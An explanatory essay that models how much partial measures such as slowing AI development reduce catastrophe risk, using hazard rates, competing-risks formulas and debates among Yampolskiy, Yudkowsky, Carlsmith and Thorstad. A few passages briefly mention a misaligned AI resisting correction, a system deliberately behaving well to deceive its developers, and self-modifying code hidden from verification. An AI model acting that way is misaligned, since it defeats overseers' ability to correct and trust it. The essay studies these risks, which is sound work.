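# How much is a partial reduction in AI catastrophe risk worth, compared with ending the risk for good?

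## Why a small yearly risk can make partial measures look pointless

Some researchers believe that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could lead to catastrophe, which here means that humans irreversibly lose control over AI or that AI causes human extinction. Most of their accounts start with a failure of alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. A misaligned system that is capable enough might resist correction. Some proposed responses aim to end this danger for good, while partial measures only reduce or delay it. The best-known partial measure is slowing the development of the most capable systems. How much a partial measure is worth depends heavily on how risk adds up over time.

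If the chance of catastrophe is 1% every year (an assumption chosen for easy arithmetic, not a forecast), the chance of getting through a century is 0.99^100, or about 37%. That leaves a 63% chance of catastrophe. Halving the yearly risk lowers the chance over a century to 39%, but the difference shrinks over longer periods. Over 500 years the two figures are 99% and 92%, and over a thousand years both exceed 99%. With any constant yearly risk, however small, the total chance of catastrophe approaches 100% as the years add up.

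### Hazard rate and cumulative hazard

The hazard rate, λ, is the chance per year that the catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Cumulative hazard, H, is the hazard rate added up over time. The survival probability, S, is the chance of reaching a given date without a catastrophe. In symbols, for a period of t years:

H(t) = ∫₀ᵗ λ(s) ds

S(t) = e^(−H(t))

Probability of catastrophe by time t = 1 − e^(−H(t))

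With a constant rate, H is λ times t. A rate of 0.01 over 100 years gives H = 1, and 1 − e^(−1) is the 63% from before. H is not a probability, so it can go well above 1.

Catastrophe is eventually certain only if the cumulative hazard, H, grows without limit, which may not happen even if the yearly rate always stays above zero. For example, suppose the rate starts at 1% a year and halves every twenty years. H then never exceeds 0.29, and the chance that a catastrophe ever happens is 25%.

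Public estimates of AI risk are usually single totals rather than yearly rates. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%, and that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". "Doom" in that debate is broader than catastrophe as defined above, since it also covers people using AI as a weapon. A total of 25% could come from the slowly falling rate in the last paragraph, or from a rate of 2.9% a year for ten years and nothing afterwards. The total doesn't show which is right, yet a measure that halves the risk for the next decade is worth far more if all the risk falls in those ten years.

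### The futility argument

The arithmetic of a constant yearly risk, combined with a few claims about AI, leads to a bleak conclusion. The argument below is a reconstruction built from claims that different authors have defended separately.

1. Many developers will become able to build AI systems that could cause a catastrophe.
2. They will keep that ability for many years, with no end date.
3. In each of those years there is some chance that one of them deploys a misaligned system and a catastrophe follows. This chance never falls below some fixed level.
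4. Cumulative hazard therefore grows without limit, and catastrophe is certain in the end unless something ends the danger permanently.
5. A partial measure lowers the yearly chance or postpones it, and does nothing to make a permanent end more likely.
6. A measure has value only if it changes the eventual outcome.

So only a permanent end matters, and partial measures are worth nothing.

People who reason this way tend not to state two of these claims: that a partial measure does nothing to hasten a permanent end to the risk, and that only the eventual outcome matters. Unstated premises are common in the debate. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used a group of language models to extract the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, and found at least one implicit premise behind 76% of them.

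Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, comes closer than any other writer considered here to concluding that partial measures are futile. In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he compared controlling superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to building a "perpetual safety machine", which he considers as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. He said developers would have to produce the most complex software ever without a single bug on the first try, then keep it free of bugs for a hundred years or more. More effort might raise confidence in a system to 99.9% or higher, he said, but a system that makes a billion decisions a second for a century will still make a mistake at some point.

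That last remark is the cumulative-hazard argument with decisions in place of years. A billion decisions a second comes to about 3 × 10¹⁸ in a century. If each one carried an assumed one-in-10¹⁸ chance of catastrophe, H would be about 3.2 and a catastrophe within the century would be 96% likely. At one in 10²⁰, a catastrophe would be 3% likely. Both systems would fail eventually over an unlimited future, but their risks over a century are very different.

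Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) argues that advanced systems can never be fully controllable and so will always carry some risk. On Nate Hagens's podcast, *The Great Simplification* (2026), he drew the policy conclusion: "A pause is not enough. It has to be a permanent ban."

Yampolskiy still sees some value in partial measures. When Hagens suggested that "safer" is like "half pregnant", Yampolskiy answered that safer methods buy time, though he added that new systems may already be dangerous while developers are still testing them. He told Fridman that defenders can keep up for a while, but not indefinitely. He also strongly supports regulation because red tape slows development, even though he considers the rules largely unenforceable.

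Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), have made much of the case that the danger will persist. In *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons for pessimism, Yudkowsky wrote that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. He argued that if all the powerful actors hold back together, that "just delays this time limit", unless both hardware and software progress stop completely worldwide. In his 2023 TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs.

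Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect any ban on AI development to fail eventually, but they don't conclude that a ban would be futile. In their answer to *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say that researchers would eventually find much more efficient ways to build AI, or some rogue actor would get around the ban. They then ask how much time humanity can gain and what to do with it. They suggest using several decades to raise human intelligence through biotechnology, so that the resulting researchers have a chance of getting superintelligence right on the first attempt. They wouldn't want a permanent ban even if one were possible, because they think it only has to last long enough for humanity to make the transition to superintelligence safely.

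None of the writers cited above says outright that partial measures have no value, though it can be inferred from what they say. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, reports the view second-hand. Among the opinions she has heard is that slowing AI is futile because "you'll probably just die a few years later", but she names nobody who holds it. She suggests, in what she calls a weak guess and possibly unfair, that people who think about AI risk tend to treat any force above zero as unlimited, so they count a delay that can't last forever as no delay at all.

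### Why alignment might come late, or never

A lasting solution to alignment is the most obvious thing that could end the danger. Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting an enormous number of internal values until its behaviour scores well, and a system can score well for reasons its developers never intended. In another answer on their book's website, *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody is anywhere close to growing an AI that robustly cares about what its designers want. They add that alignment research needs serial effort, meaning steps that have to follow one another, so hiring more people can only partly make up for having fewer years.

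Engineers usually make things safe by learning from failures. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that this stops working once a system is capable enough to kill everyone, and that some failures, such as a system deliberately behaving well to deceive its developers, will only appear near or beyond that point. But he thinks ordinary human science could solve the problem if it had a hundred years and unlimited retries.

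Yampolskiy claims that no solution exists. A program that checks whether an AI is safe must itself be checked, as must any program that checks it, and so on without end. A self-modifying system can also store parts of its code elsewhere, where no proof about the system would cover them.

Part of this disagreement comes from how each defines success. Yudkowsky says alignment was solved if there are any survivors, while Yampolskiy wants no serious error, ever. A field could meet Yudkowsky's standard without ever meeting Yampolskiy's, and the hazard rate would then fall a long way without reaching zero. Whether catastrophe would still be certain depends on whether the rate keeps falling or levels off.

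A technical solution may not be enough either. If one developer learns to align its systems and the others don't, the others' systems remain dangerous. *AGI Ruin* therefore calls for an aligned system powerful enough to stop anyone else from building a misaligned one. A solution that takes so little money and effort that every developer adopts it might achieve the same result less drastically.

### The buying-time view

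Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, makes the opposing case in a 2026 essay on capability restraint, which means holding back AI development when safety requires it. He starts from the claim that "Safety progress takes time." At each stage of development, people fail if they don't have long enough to make sure that the next generation of systems won't destroy humanity. A delay or a lower hazard rate keeps the world intact while that work goes on, so it can change the eventual outcome even if it doesn't end the risk.

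If the risk of catastrophe is 1% a year until research ends the danger completely in year 30, the total chance of catastrophe is 26%. Halving the yearly risk lowers the total to 14%, and the gap never closes because no risk remains after year 30. A fixed date is artificial. In a more realistic model, the dates of the catastrophe and the solution are both unknown, and the outcome depends on which comes first.

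Carlsmith expects that even limited or temporary success at restraint could make a significant difference, though he doubts that a pause could last for decades. Governments can monitor large data centres, but they have much more trouble monitoring research into better algorithms, and better algorithms let a rogue project do more with less hardware. He thinks a large coalition of countries could probably maintain a pause for at least a few years, and that these would be the most valuable years for alignment research.

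The extra time helps only if someone uses it to reduce the risk. Human alignment researchers are scarce and slow, so Carlsmith puts much of his hope in AI systems that do alignment research, which requires making those systems safe. He would prefer safety standards that apply again at every new level of capability, with a real route to approval for developers who meet them. He rejects the idea of one long pause in which researchers solve the problem permanently. His approach looks more like continually lowering the yearly risk than ending it on a single date.

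He acknowledges that restraint could concentrate power or give authoritarian states an advantage, and that other threats to humanity continue while the world waits. He allows that these drawbacks could outweigh the benefits of a particular scheme for restraint, even when a significant risk of misalignment remains.

The buying-time view and the futility argument differ on whether a partial measure can improve the chance of ending the risk for good before a catastrophe. If Yampolskiy is right that nobody can ever control superintelligence, more years of research won't produce a solution, and the only way to end the risk permanently is never to build it. Extra time might still help governments agree on a ban, though that is an inference from his position.

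### Four kinds of measure

"Reducing the risk" can mean several things. A temporary cut lowers the yearly risk for a limited period, as emergency restrictions that later expire might do. A lasting cut lowers it for as long as the danger exists. A delay makes the danger start later. A faster end leaves the yearly risk unchanged but makes the danger end sooner, for instance through more alignment research.

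The table applies each of them to the same case, which assumes that the rate is 1% a year and the danger ends in year 30. The sizes of the changes are also assumed, so the ranking is not evidence that one is better than another.

| Measure | Assumed change | Cumulative hazard | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.30 | 26% |
| Temporary cut | Rate halved for the first 10 years | 0.25 | 22% |
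| Lasting cut | Rate halved for all 30 years | 0.15 | 14% |
| Delay | Danger begins 5 years later, still ends in year 30 | 0.25 | 22% |
| Faster end | Danger ends in year 20 | 0.20 | 18% |

The figure for the delay depends on research continuing during it. If research also stops for five years, the danger runs from year 5 to year 35, cumulative hazard returns to 0.30, and the catastrophe is as likely as before, only later. Real policies also mix these types. For example, a pause in building more capable systems is a delay, but it could also end the danger sooner if researchers use the time well.

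## Valuing a risk cut when the danger never ends

Suppose the futility argument is right that the chance of catastrophe will stay the same in every century, forever. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad works out what a cut in risk is worth under that assumption, using a model he credits to another philosopher, Toby Ord. Thorstad is writing about existential risk, which is broader than catastrophe as defined here. It covers human extinction, or the permanent destruction of humanity's potential, from any cause, including engineered pandemics as well as AI. The model, however, counts only extinction.

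### The simple model

Let v be the value of one century of human existence, and r the chance that humanity dies out in any given century. A century counts only if humanity survives it, and nothing after extinction has any value. The coming century is then worth (1 − r)v in expectation, the one after it (1 − r)²v, and so on. The value of the whole future, V, is the sum:

V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

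At a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1% it is worth 999.

Now suppose a measure cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves every later century alone. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. If humanity does survive it, the reward is this century's value plus the value of everything after it, v + v(1 − r)/r, which simplifies to v/r. So the measure is worth:

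fr × v/r = fv

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction doesn't depend on how high the risk is. When the risk is higher, the cut removes more probability of catastrophe, but the future it protects is shorter by the same factor. Halving this century's risk from 20% to 10% raises the value of the future from 4 centuries to 4.5, and halving it from 2% to 1% raises the value from 49 to 49.5, a gain of half a century in both cases.

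A permanent cut is worth more. If the risk falls by a fraction f in every century, the gain is f/(1 − f) × v/r. Permanently halving a 20% risk lengthens the expected future from 4 centuries to 9, a gain of 5. Permanently cutting that risk by a tenth adds five-ninths of a century, and cutting it by nine-tenths adds 45 centuries.

Measuring cuts as fractions of the risk may make the pessimist's case look stronger than it is, because halving a large risk is probably harder than halving a small one. Thorstad therefore also considers cuts of a fixed number of percentage points. By this measure, a given cut is worth less when the risk is higher. Taking one percentage point off this century's risk is worth a twentieth of a century if the risk is 20%, and half a century if it is 2%.

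That matters for AI, because r includes every other cause of extinction. If AI accounts for 5 percentage points of a 20% risk per century, halving the AI part for one century removes 2.5 points, which is worth an eighth of a century, or 12.5 years. If AI were the only danger, halving the same 5% risk for one century would be worth 50 years.

Thorstad argues against the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value, and a ceiling of one century of human existence is certainly not astronomical. He points out that a one-in-a-trillion cut might be worth less than lifting several people out of poverty. But with 8 billion people alive, even a cut of one part in ten thousand in this century's risk is worth about 80 million years of human life on this model. Thorstad accepts that reducing existential risk could still be quite valuable.

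### Probability of catastrophe and expected survival time

The futility argument's measure of success is the chance of eventual catastrophe, which stays at 100% after any partial cut, so nothing in the last few paragraphs counts by that measure. A partial cut does increase expected survival time, which is 1/λ at a constant hazard rate λ. At a rate of 5% a year, expected survival time is 20 years. The table compares three measures at that assumed rate.

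| Measure | Chance of surviving 50 years | Chance of eventual catastrophe | Expected survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 100% | 20 years |
| Rate halved for 10 years | 11% | 100% | 24.4 years |
| Danger begins 5 years later | 11% | 100% | 25 years |
| Rate halved permanently | 29% | 100% | 40 years |

Halving the yearly risk for ten years adds 4.4 years to humanity's expected survival time. The gain would be five years if humanity were certain to survive all ten years. After year ten, the yearly risk returns to its original level, but the chance of reaching any later date stays 28% higher than it would have been, because cumulative hazard is lower by 0.25.

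Delaying the danger adds exactly the length of the delay to expected survival time, provided that the danger is no worse when it arrives. Those added years are the benefit of slowing AI, which answers the complaint, reported by Grace, that doing so only means dying a few years later. People likewise value medicine for the time it gives them, even though it has never reduced anyone's chance of eventually dying.

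If nothing can ever end the danger, no all-or-nothing strategy can succeed, and extra survival time is all we can gain. A few more years may seem trivial next to the millions humanity could have had, but those millions aren't available in this case. The futility argument works only if a permanent end to the danger is possible, since otherwise it implies that nothing is worth doing.

### When later centuries are worth more

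Assuming that every century has the same value is a strong assumption, because later centuries might have larger populations or longer or better lives. Thorstad tries several patterns of growth. In his linear case, the century N centuries from now is worth N times as much as the present one. In the quadratic case it is worth N² times as much, and in the cubic case N³, which is roughly what would happen if people settled space in all directions at a fixed speed. The figures below give the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, as a multiple of the present century's value.

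| Growth in value | Risk 20% a century | Risk 2% | Risk 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Linear | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| Quadratic | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 |
| Cubic | 60.5 | 73,505 | about 75 million |

If the value of each century grows over time, a cut in risk is worth more at every level of risk. The increase is far larger when risk is low, because humanity has to survive to reach the more valuable later centuries, and at 20% risk per century it probably won't. Thorstad is wary of assuming cubic growth, because demographers' best models project a shrinking population and expansion into space would have to start soon to affect the result much.

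At a risk of 20% a century, the model's sum becomes infinite if value grows exponentially by 25% or more a century, which is only about 0.22% a year. Thorstad considers endless exponential growth implausible. Income per person growing at 2.1% a year from today's $12,000 would pass 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 110 centuries. This is a good reason to reject endless growth, but it leaves open how large the future could get before growth levels off.

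In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Arvo Muñoz Morán rebuilds the model in years instead of centuries and runs it on twenty combinations of risk and growth. If each year has the same value, the future is worth the value of one year times the expected number of years survived. Muñoz Morán considers a 0.01% cut in the existing risk realistic for a measure. If such a cut lasts five years, it is worth about four hours of present-day human existence if risk stays constant and value doesn't grow, and about 55,000 years if value grows cubically and a dangerous period gives way to much lower risk. The measure is the same in both cases, and only the assumptions about the future differ. Muñoz Morán warns that there is very little data to fit such a model to, and that readers should be especially careful with its specific numbers.

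### When risk falls by itself

Muñoz Morán also tries a yearly risk that declines exponentially towards a floor above zero. With no growth in value, the decline raises the value of a 0.01% cut lasting fifty years only slightly, from 0.0047 to 0.0050 years. With cubic growth, it raises the cut's value from 3.4 to 5.6 years. These results depend on how fast the risk falls and where the floor is, and there is little evidence for the settings chosen.

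The level at which the risk settles matters more than its decline to that level. If that level is above zero, catastrophe is still certain eventually, and Muñoz Morán proves that the expected value of the future is finite for every pattern of growth in the report. The proof fails if the risk decays exponentially to zero.

In that case, the probability of catastrophe becomes the useful measure of success, and expected survival time stops being one. In the earlier example, a hazard rate that starts at 1% a year and halves every twenty years gives a 25% chance that the catastrophe ever happens. Leaving aside every other danger, humanity has a 75% chance of surviving indefinitely, so expected survival time is infinite with or without a risk cut. But halving the rate for just the first twenty years lowers the probability of catastrophe from 25% to 19%. So a temporary cut does change the eventual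 outcome here, even though it doesn't speed up the decline in the hazard rate.

### How long a measure lasts

The large gains in the simple model come from permanent cuts in risk, and Thorstad doubts that anyone can make one. He accepts that people today could found institutions that reduce risk for several centuries. But if every century has the same value, removing all risk for N centuries adds only N centuries' worth of value, and he finds it hard to believe that today's institutions or their successors will still be lowering risk millions of years from now.

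Muñoz Morán is more sceptical still, and hypothesises that a measure's effects are unlikely to last more than fifty years. One of the report's examples is a law restricting computing power for AI that the next government is expected to repeal after five years. Political and technological change also weakens measures over time. Other people might also have taken the same measure later. If someone else would have passed an equivalent law in year five, a ten-year law should be credited with less than ten years of protection.

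Making a risk cut last longer also has diminishing returns. With constant risk and value, a 0.01% cut is worth a little under two days if it lasts fifty years and about sixteen days if it lasts two thousand. Lasting forty times as long makes the cut only roughly nine times as valuable, because humanity may not survive to benefit from the later protection.

Commenting on the version that Rethink Priorities posted to the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader objected that benign AI or self-sustaining settlements on other planets could reduce risk enormously for a very long time. Muñoz Morán agreed about their likely impact but said any single intervention is unlikely to bring them much closer.

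Even a short-lived measure has value, since halving a 5% yearly risk for only five years adds 2.4 years of expected survival. But doubts about whether measures will last limit what partial measures can achieve, and they most weaken arguments that value a temporary rule as if it were permanent.

### Certainty about a constant rate

The constant rate assumed so far is a concession to the futility argument, and it has very odd consequences if taken literally. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an online critique of Thorstad, starts from the Stern Review, a British report on the economics of climate change, which put the chance of extinction at 0.1% a year. At that rate, the chance of surviving a century is about 90%, which sounds reasonable, but the chance of surviving ten thousand years is less than 1 in 22,000.

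In a comment on the Rethink Priorities post, a reader, Dan, made a similar point about Muñoz Morán's model. The model's default risk after the dangerous period is one in ten thousand a year, which implies a chance of about 10⁻⁴³ of lasting another million years. Even a civilisation that had already lasted two million years would have the same chance of lasting the next million. Muñoz Morán agreed in reply that risk is unlikely to stay constant over long eras and that the defaults lack data. At Thorstad's illustrative 20% a century, the chance of surviving a million years is about 10⁻⁹⁶⁹, and nobody knows enough about the next million years to justify a number like that.

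The trouble comes from treating the rate as known. If it is unknown, each century that humanity survives is evidence that the rate is low. In Dan's simple version, the risk per century is constant but equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. The chance of surviving n centuries is then the average of (1 − r)ⁿ over all possible rates r, which is 1/(n + 1). After a hundred centuries that is about 1%, compared with about two in ten billion if the risk is known to be 20% per century.

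A commenter on *the discount rate is not zero*, another forum post, connects this to economist Martin Weitzman's result that the lowest plausible discount rate dominates the average over long periods, because scenarios with high rates soon carry almost no weight. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 20% or 0.2% a century. A permanent halving adds 5 centuries if the risk is 20% and 500 if it is 0.2%, or about 250 on average. Putting the average risk of 10.1% into the formula would give only about 10 centuries.

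If all centuries are equally valuable, uncertainty about the level of a constant risk does not raise the value of a cut that lasts one century. Halving this century's risk adds half a century whether the risk is 20% or 0.2%, so it adds half a century on average. The same uncertainty does raise the value of long-lasting cuts, and of any cut if later centuries are worth more. If later centuries are not worth more, uncertainty raises the value of a one-century cut only if the risk might fall over time.

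The main dispute is over how much credence that possibility deserves. The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell argues that a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the expected stakes high, so Thorstad can't dismiss lasting safety just because he finds the arguments for it inconclusive. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog similarly objects in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* that the model keeps the value of the future low only if the probability of reaching a large future falls in proportion to its size, and that any real doubt about this makes the stakes high again.

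Thorstad's *The nontrivial probability gambit* (2025) replies to both. He says that a probability of 1% needs evidence like any other claim. People can invent endless scenarios with enormous stakes, and since most of them contradict one another, most must have tiny probabilities. Astronomical value also depends on a very demanding version of lasting safety, in which risk is 10–20% this century, falls by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and then stays down for perhaps a million or a billion years. Yetter-Chappell answered in the comments that his figures were illustrative and his point was about how expected value works.

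Thorstad is right that naming a scenario doesn't justify giving it a 1% probability. But the futility argument requires near-certainty that risk will never fall far enough, for long enough, to give humanity a real chance of lasting, which is a much stronger claim than scepticism about astronomical value. Thorstad's case doesn't establish this, and his 2023 paper explicitly sets aside the argument that AI itself might bring lasting safety. Suppose the risk is 20% this century, with a 1% chance that it then disappears for good and a 99% chance that it stays at 20% a century forever. Humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely is then 0.8%, and halving the risk for this century alone raises it to 0.9%.

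## Valuing a risk cut when something may end the danger

In the last example, the danger could end only on one fixed date. But nobody knows when the danger might end for good or when a catastrophe might happen, so it makes sense to treat the two events as a race over which comes first.

The model needs one new quantity, the ending rate μ, which is the chance per year that something ends the danger for good, given that neither a catastrophe nor an end has come yet. A cheap alignment method that every developer adopts would count as an end. All the rates below are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic, so the results are not forecasts.

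### Deriving the chance of catastrophe

The danger continues for as long as neither event has happened. With two ways for it to stop, the rates add up, so the chance that the danger is still there at time t is e^(−(λ + μ)t). For the catastrophe to happen in a short interval dt at time t, the danger must have lasted until then and the catastrophe must strike in that interval. The probability of both is λe^(−(λ + μ)t) dt. Adding this up over time gives:

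P(catastrophe by time t) = λ/(λ + μ) × (1 − e^(−(λ + μ)t))

P(catastrophe ever) = λ/(λ + μ)

The danger ends safely with the remaining probability, μ/(λ + μ), so the odds of catastrophe are simply λ to μ.

Statisticians call this a competing-risks calculation, a standard method in medicine. *Target Trial Emulation Using Hospital-Based Observational Data*, which uses COVID-19 as its example, applies the same formula to the two ways a patient can leave hospital, by dying or by going home. Patients who go home can no longer die in hospital, so even if the daily risk of death there stays constant, not all patients die there.

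The medical literature also explains where the futility argument's 100% comes from. When only one event is possible, the formula 1 − e^(−H) converts its rate into its probability. When several are possible, the probability of each depends on the rates of all of them, as *Estimation of the adjusted cause‐specific cumulative probability using flexible regression models* explains. Even if the causes of death are independent, applying the formula to one cause's rate gives only the chance of dying from that cause in a hypothetical world where nobody can die of anything else, according to *Flexible parametric modelling of cause-specific hazards to estimate cumulative incidence functions*. The futility argument's 100% is likewise the chance of catastrophe in a hypothetical world where the danger can't end.

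*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses a similar structure. Each year of a dangerous period carries a chance d of extinction and a separate chance, 1 − p, of leaving the current "epistemic regime", roughly the era that present knowledge can describe. Humanity survives to leave the regime with probability (1 − p)/(1 − p(1 − d)). Setting both yearly chances at 5% gives 51%, close to the 50% from the continuous formula. Leaving the regime isn't quite the same as ending the danger, but the arithmetic is the same. The paper concludes that the harm from the added extinction risk depends crucially on how valuable the future after the exit would be.

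### A worked example

If λ and μ are both 5% a year, the chance of catastrophe is 50%, and it takes ten years on average for one of the two events to happen. The table shows how several measures change the result.

| Measure | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Hazard rate halved for 10 years | 41% |
| Hazard rate halved permanently | 33% |
| Ending rate doubled permanently | 33% |
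| Hazard rate halved and ending rate doubled | 20% |
| Hazard rate cut to zero for 10 years | 30% |
| Both rates halved | 50% |

Halving the hazard rate λ helps exactly as much as doubling the ending rate μ, because each halves the odds of catastrophe. Halving λ does not speed up alignment research, so μ stays at 5%. But the chance that the danger ends safely rises from 50% to 67%, because humanity is more likely to still be in control when the solution arrives. The futility argument's claim that a partial measure does nothing to make a permanent end more likely is therefore false.

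Halving the hazard rate lowers the chance of a catastrophe within the first ten years to 18%. Doubling the ending rate lowers it only to 26%, because the yearly risk stays the same until the danger ends. People who care about the next decade as well as the final outcome therefore have a reason to prefer halving the hazard rate.

If the hazard rate is halved for only ten years, the two rates add up to 7.5% a year during that time. After ten years, there is an 18% chance that the catastrophe has happened and a 47% chance that the danger is still there. If it is, the original rates return and the chance of catastrophe is 50% from then on, which adds 24 percentage points and brings the total to 41%. The ten-year cut achieves 53% of the risk reduction that a permanent cut would, because there is a 53% chance that the catastrophe happens or the danger ends before the cut expires.

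Removing the hazard for ten years does more good than halving it forever. There is a 39% chance that the danger ends during those safe years, and if it doesn't, humanity again faces a 50% chance of catastrophe. So a temporary measure can have a large effect on the eventual outcome, provided that work to end the danger continues in the meantime.

### When a slowdown also slows the solution

The last row of the table is there because of that proviso. If a slowdown halves both the rate at which dangerous systems cause catastrophes and the rate of progress on alignment, the chance of eventual catastrophe is still 50%. The slowdown does give us more time, raising the average wait until either catastrophe or a solution to alignment from ten years to twenty.

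A slowdown lowers the chance of catastrophe only if it cuts the hazard rate by a larger fraction than the ending rate. If it halves the hazard rate and lowers the ending rate from 5% to 4%, the chance of catastrophe falls to 38%. If the ending rate instead falls to 2%, the chance rises to 56%.

Carlsmith sees leaving room for alignment research as one of the main difficulties in designing any restraint on AI development. A regime that shuts down almost all AI work can block the alignment research it was supposed to make time for, especially if much of that research depends on capable AI systems, as he expects.

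Other models assume that slowing AI development does not slow safety progress. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) describe two firms that choose how fast to develop AI, while a safety threshold advances at a fixed speed whatever they do. The threshold might represent the state of alignment research or how well institutions have prepared. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of the threshold, there is a risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. The risk drops to zero once the threshold catches up.

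If both firms race at full speed, safety never catches up, and disaster is eventually certain. If both pause, the danger ends after a time equal to the gap divided by the speed of safety progress. Assuming a ten-year wait and a hazard rate of 5% a year, the chance of disaster is 39%. If safety advances twice as fast, the wait halves and the chance falls to 22%. A pause looks very good in this model, but much of that comes from assuming that safety progress doesn't depend on how fast the firms develop AI. Carlsmith worries that this might not hold in a real pause.

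### How low the ending rate has to be

The futility argument is exactly right if μ is zero. The table below keeps the hazard rate at 5% and varies the ending rate.

| Ending rate | Chance of catastrophe | With the hazard rate halved | Points saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 0.1% a year | 98% | 96% | 1.9 |
| 1% a year | 83% | 71% | 11.9 |
| 5% a year | 50% | 33% | 16.7 |
| 20% a year | 20% | 11% | 8.9 |

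At an ending rate of 0.1% a year, a solution would take a thousand years on average if nothing interrupted the search. Halving the hazard rate then lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 98.0% to 96.2%, which may be why the futility argument feels right to people who are very pessimistic about alignment. But it also almost doubles humanity's chance of getting through, from 2.0% to 3.8%. At an ending rate of 1% a year, which is still very pessimistic, halving the hazard rate lowers the chance of catastrophe by nearly 12 percentage points.

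If, as Yampolskiy claims, nobody can ever control superintelligence, the technical part of μ is zero. The ending rate could also be zero because of how developers behave. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose risk comes only from developing the technology further, so the danger ends as soon as both stop. Each firm would like to stop if its rival did too, at least once the risk is high enough. But if the firms learn too slowly of a rival's decision to stop, or have too little trust in each other's rationality, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

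In that model, a safe exit exists, but firms may never take it. Faster monitoring can therefore raise the ending rate without any progress in alignment. It doesn't always help, because a firm that can quickly confirm its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for the rival to stop first.

### Why the last percentage point is worth the most

The all-or-nothing view is partly right, because taking a percentage point off the hazard rate does more good when the rate is already low. In the table, the ending rate is again 5%, and the hazard rate falls one point at a time.

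| Cut in the yearly hazard rate | Chance of catastrophe | Points saved |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to 4% | 50.0% to 44.4% | 5.6 |
| 4% to 3% | 44.4% to 37.5% | 6.9 |
| 3% to 2% | 37.5% to 28.6% | 8.9 |
| 2% to 1% | 28.6% to 16.7% | 11.9 |
| 1% to 0% | 16.7% to 0% | 16.7 |

Cutting the last percentage point is worth three times as much as cutting the first. At a high hazard rate, removing one source of risk often means something else causes the catastrophe before the danger ends. At a hazard rate of 50% a year, cutting the rate by one percentage point lowers the chance of catastrophe by less than 0.2 points, from 90.9% to 90.7%. Someone who believes that the yearly risk is that high, and that the available measures would reduce it only slightly, has good reason to see little value in them.

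The rising returns depend on measuring cuts in percentage points. If each halving of the hazard rate takes about the same effort, returns fall in this example. Going from 5% to 2.5% saves 16.7 points, going from 2.5% to 1.25% saves 13.3, and the next halving saves 8.9. A halving saves the most, 17 points, when the hazard rate is about 1.4 times the ending rate.

Nobody knows what successive cuts in AI risk would cost. Experience in other fields suggests that the easy precautions come first and the last ones are expensive, which would offset some or all of the extra benefit of cuts made when the risk is already near zero. The table also gives no reason to skip the early cuts. Each one makes the next more valuable, so a developer who aims for zero and gets only part of the way still gains from each cut.

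### When the rates are uncertain

The examples so far have treated both rates as known. Suppose instead that the hazard rate is 5%, but the ending rate is equally likely to be 1%, if alignment turns out to be very hard, or 20%, if it turns out to be fairly tractable. The chance of catastrophe is 83% in the hard case and 20% in the tractable one, which averages to 52%. Putting the average ending rate, 10.5%, into the formula gives only 32%.

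The shortcut of putting an average ending rate into the formula underestimates the danger, because a slow end raises the chance of catastrophe more than a fast end lowers it. Compared with an ending rate of 10.5%, the slow case raises the chance by 51 percentage points and the fast case lowers it by 12. Averaging the waiting times instead overestimates the danger. The two ending rates imply average waits of 100 years and 5 years, and the midpoint of 52.5 years gives a 72% chance of catastrophe. Halving the hazard rate lowers the chance to 71% in the slow case and 11% in the fast case, an average reduction of about 10 points.

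Uncertainty about the hazard rate, by contrast, lowers the estimated chance of catastrophe. If the ending rate is 5% and the hazard rate is equally likely to be 1% or 20%, the chance of catastrophe is 48%, compared with 68% if we use the average hazard rate. Here too, halving the hazard rate reduces the chance of catastrophe by about 10 percentage points.

A similar problem came up in the comments on Ismam's forum post, *existential risk modelling with continuous time markov*, which treats unaligned AI, nuclear war and other threats as competing ways humanity could end. Ismam converted Toby Ord's probabilities for the next hundred years into yearly rates. A commenter pointed out that Ord's figures already include uncertainty about those rates, so a model that treats the rates as known will probably make the risk compound too quickly.

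People also learn how hard alignment is as time passes. In the earlier case, the ending rate is either 1% or 20%. If ten years go by with neither a catastrophe nor a solution, the probability of the hard case, with the 1% rate, rises from 50% to 87%, because someone would probably have solved alignment by then if it were tractable. The chance of eventual catastrophe rises from 52% to 75%, though the yearly hazard hasn't changed. Halving the hazard rate at that stage would still lower that chance by more than 11 percentage points.

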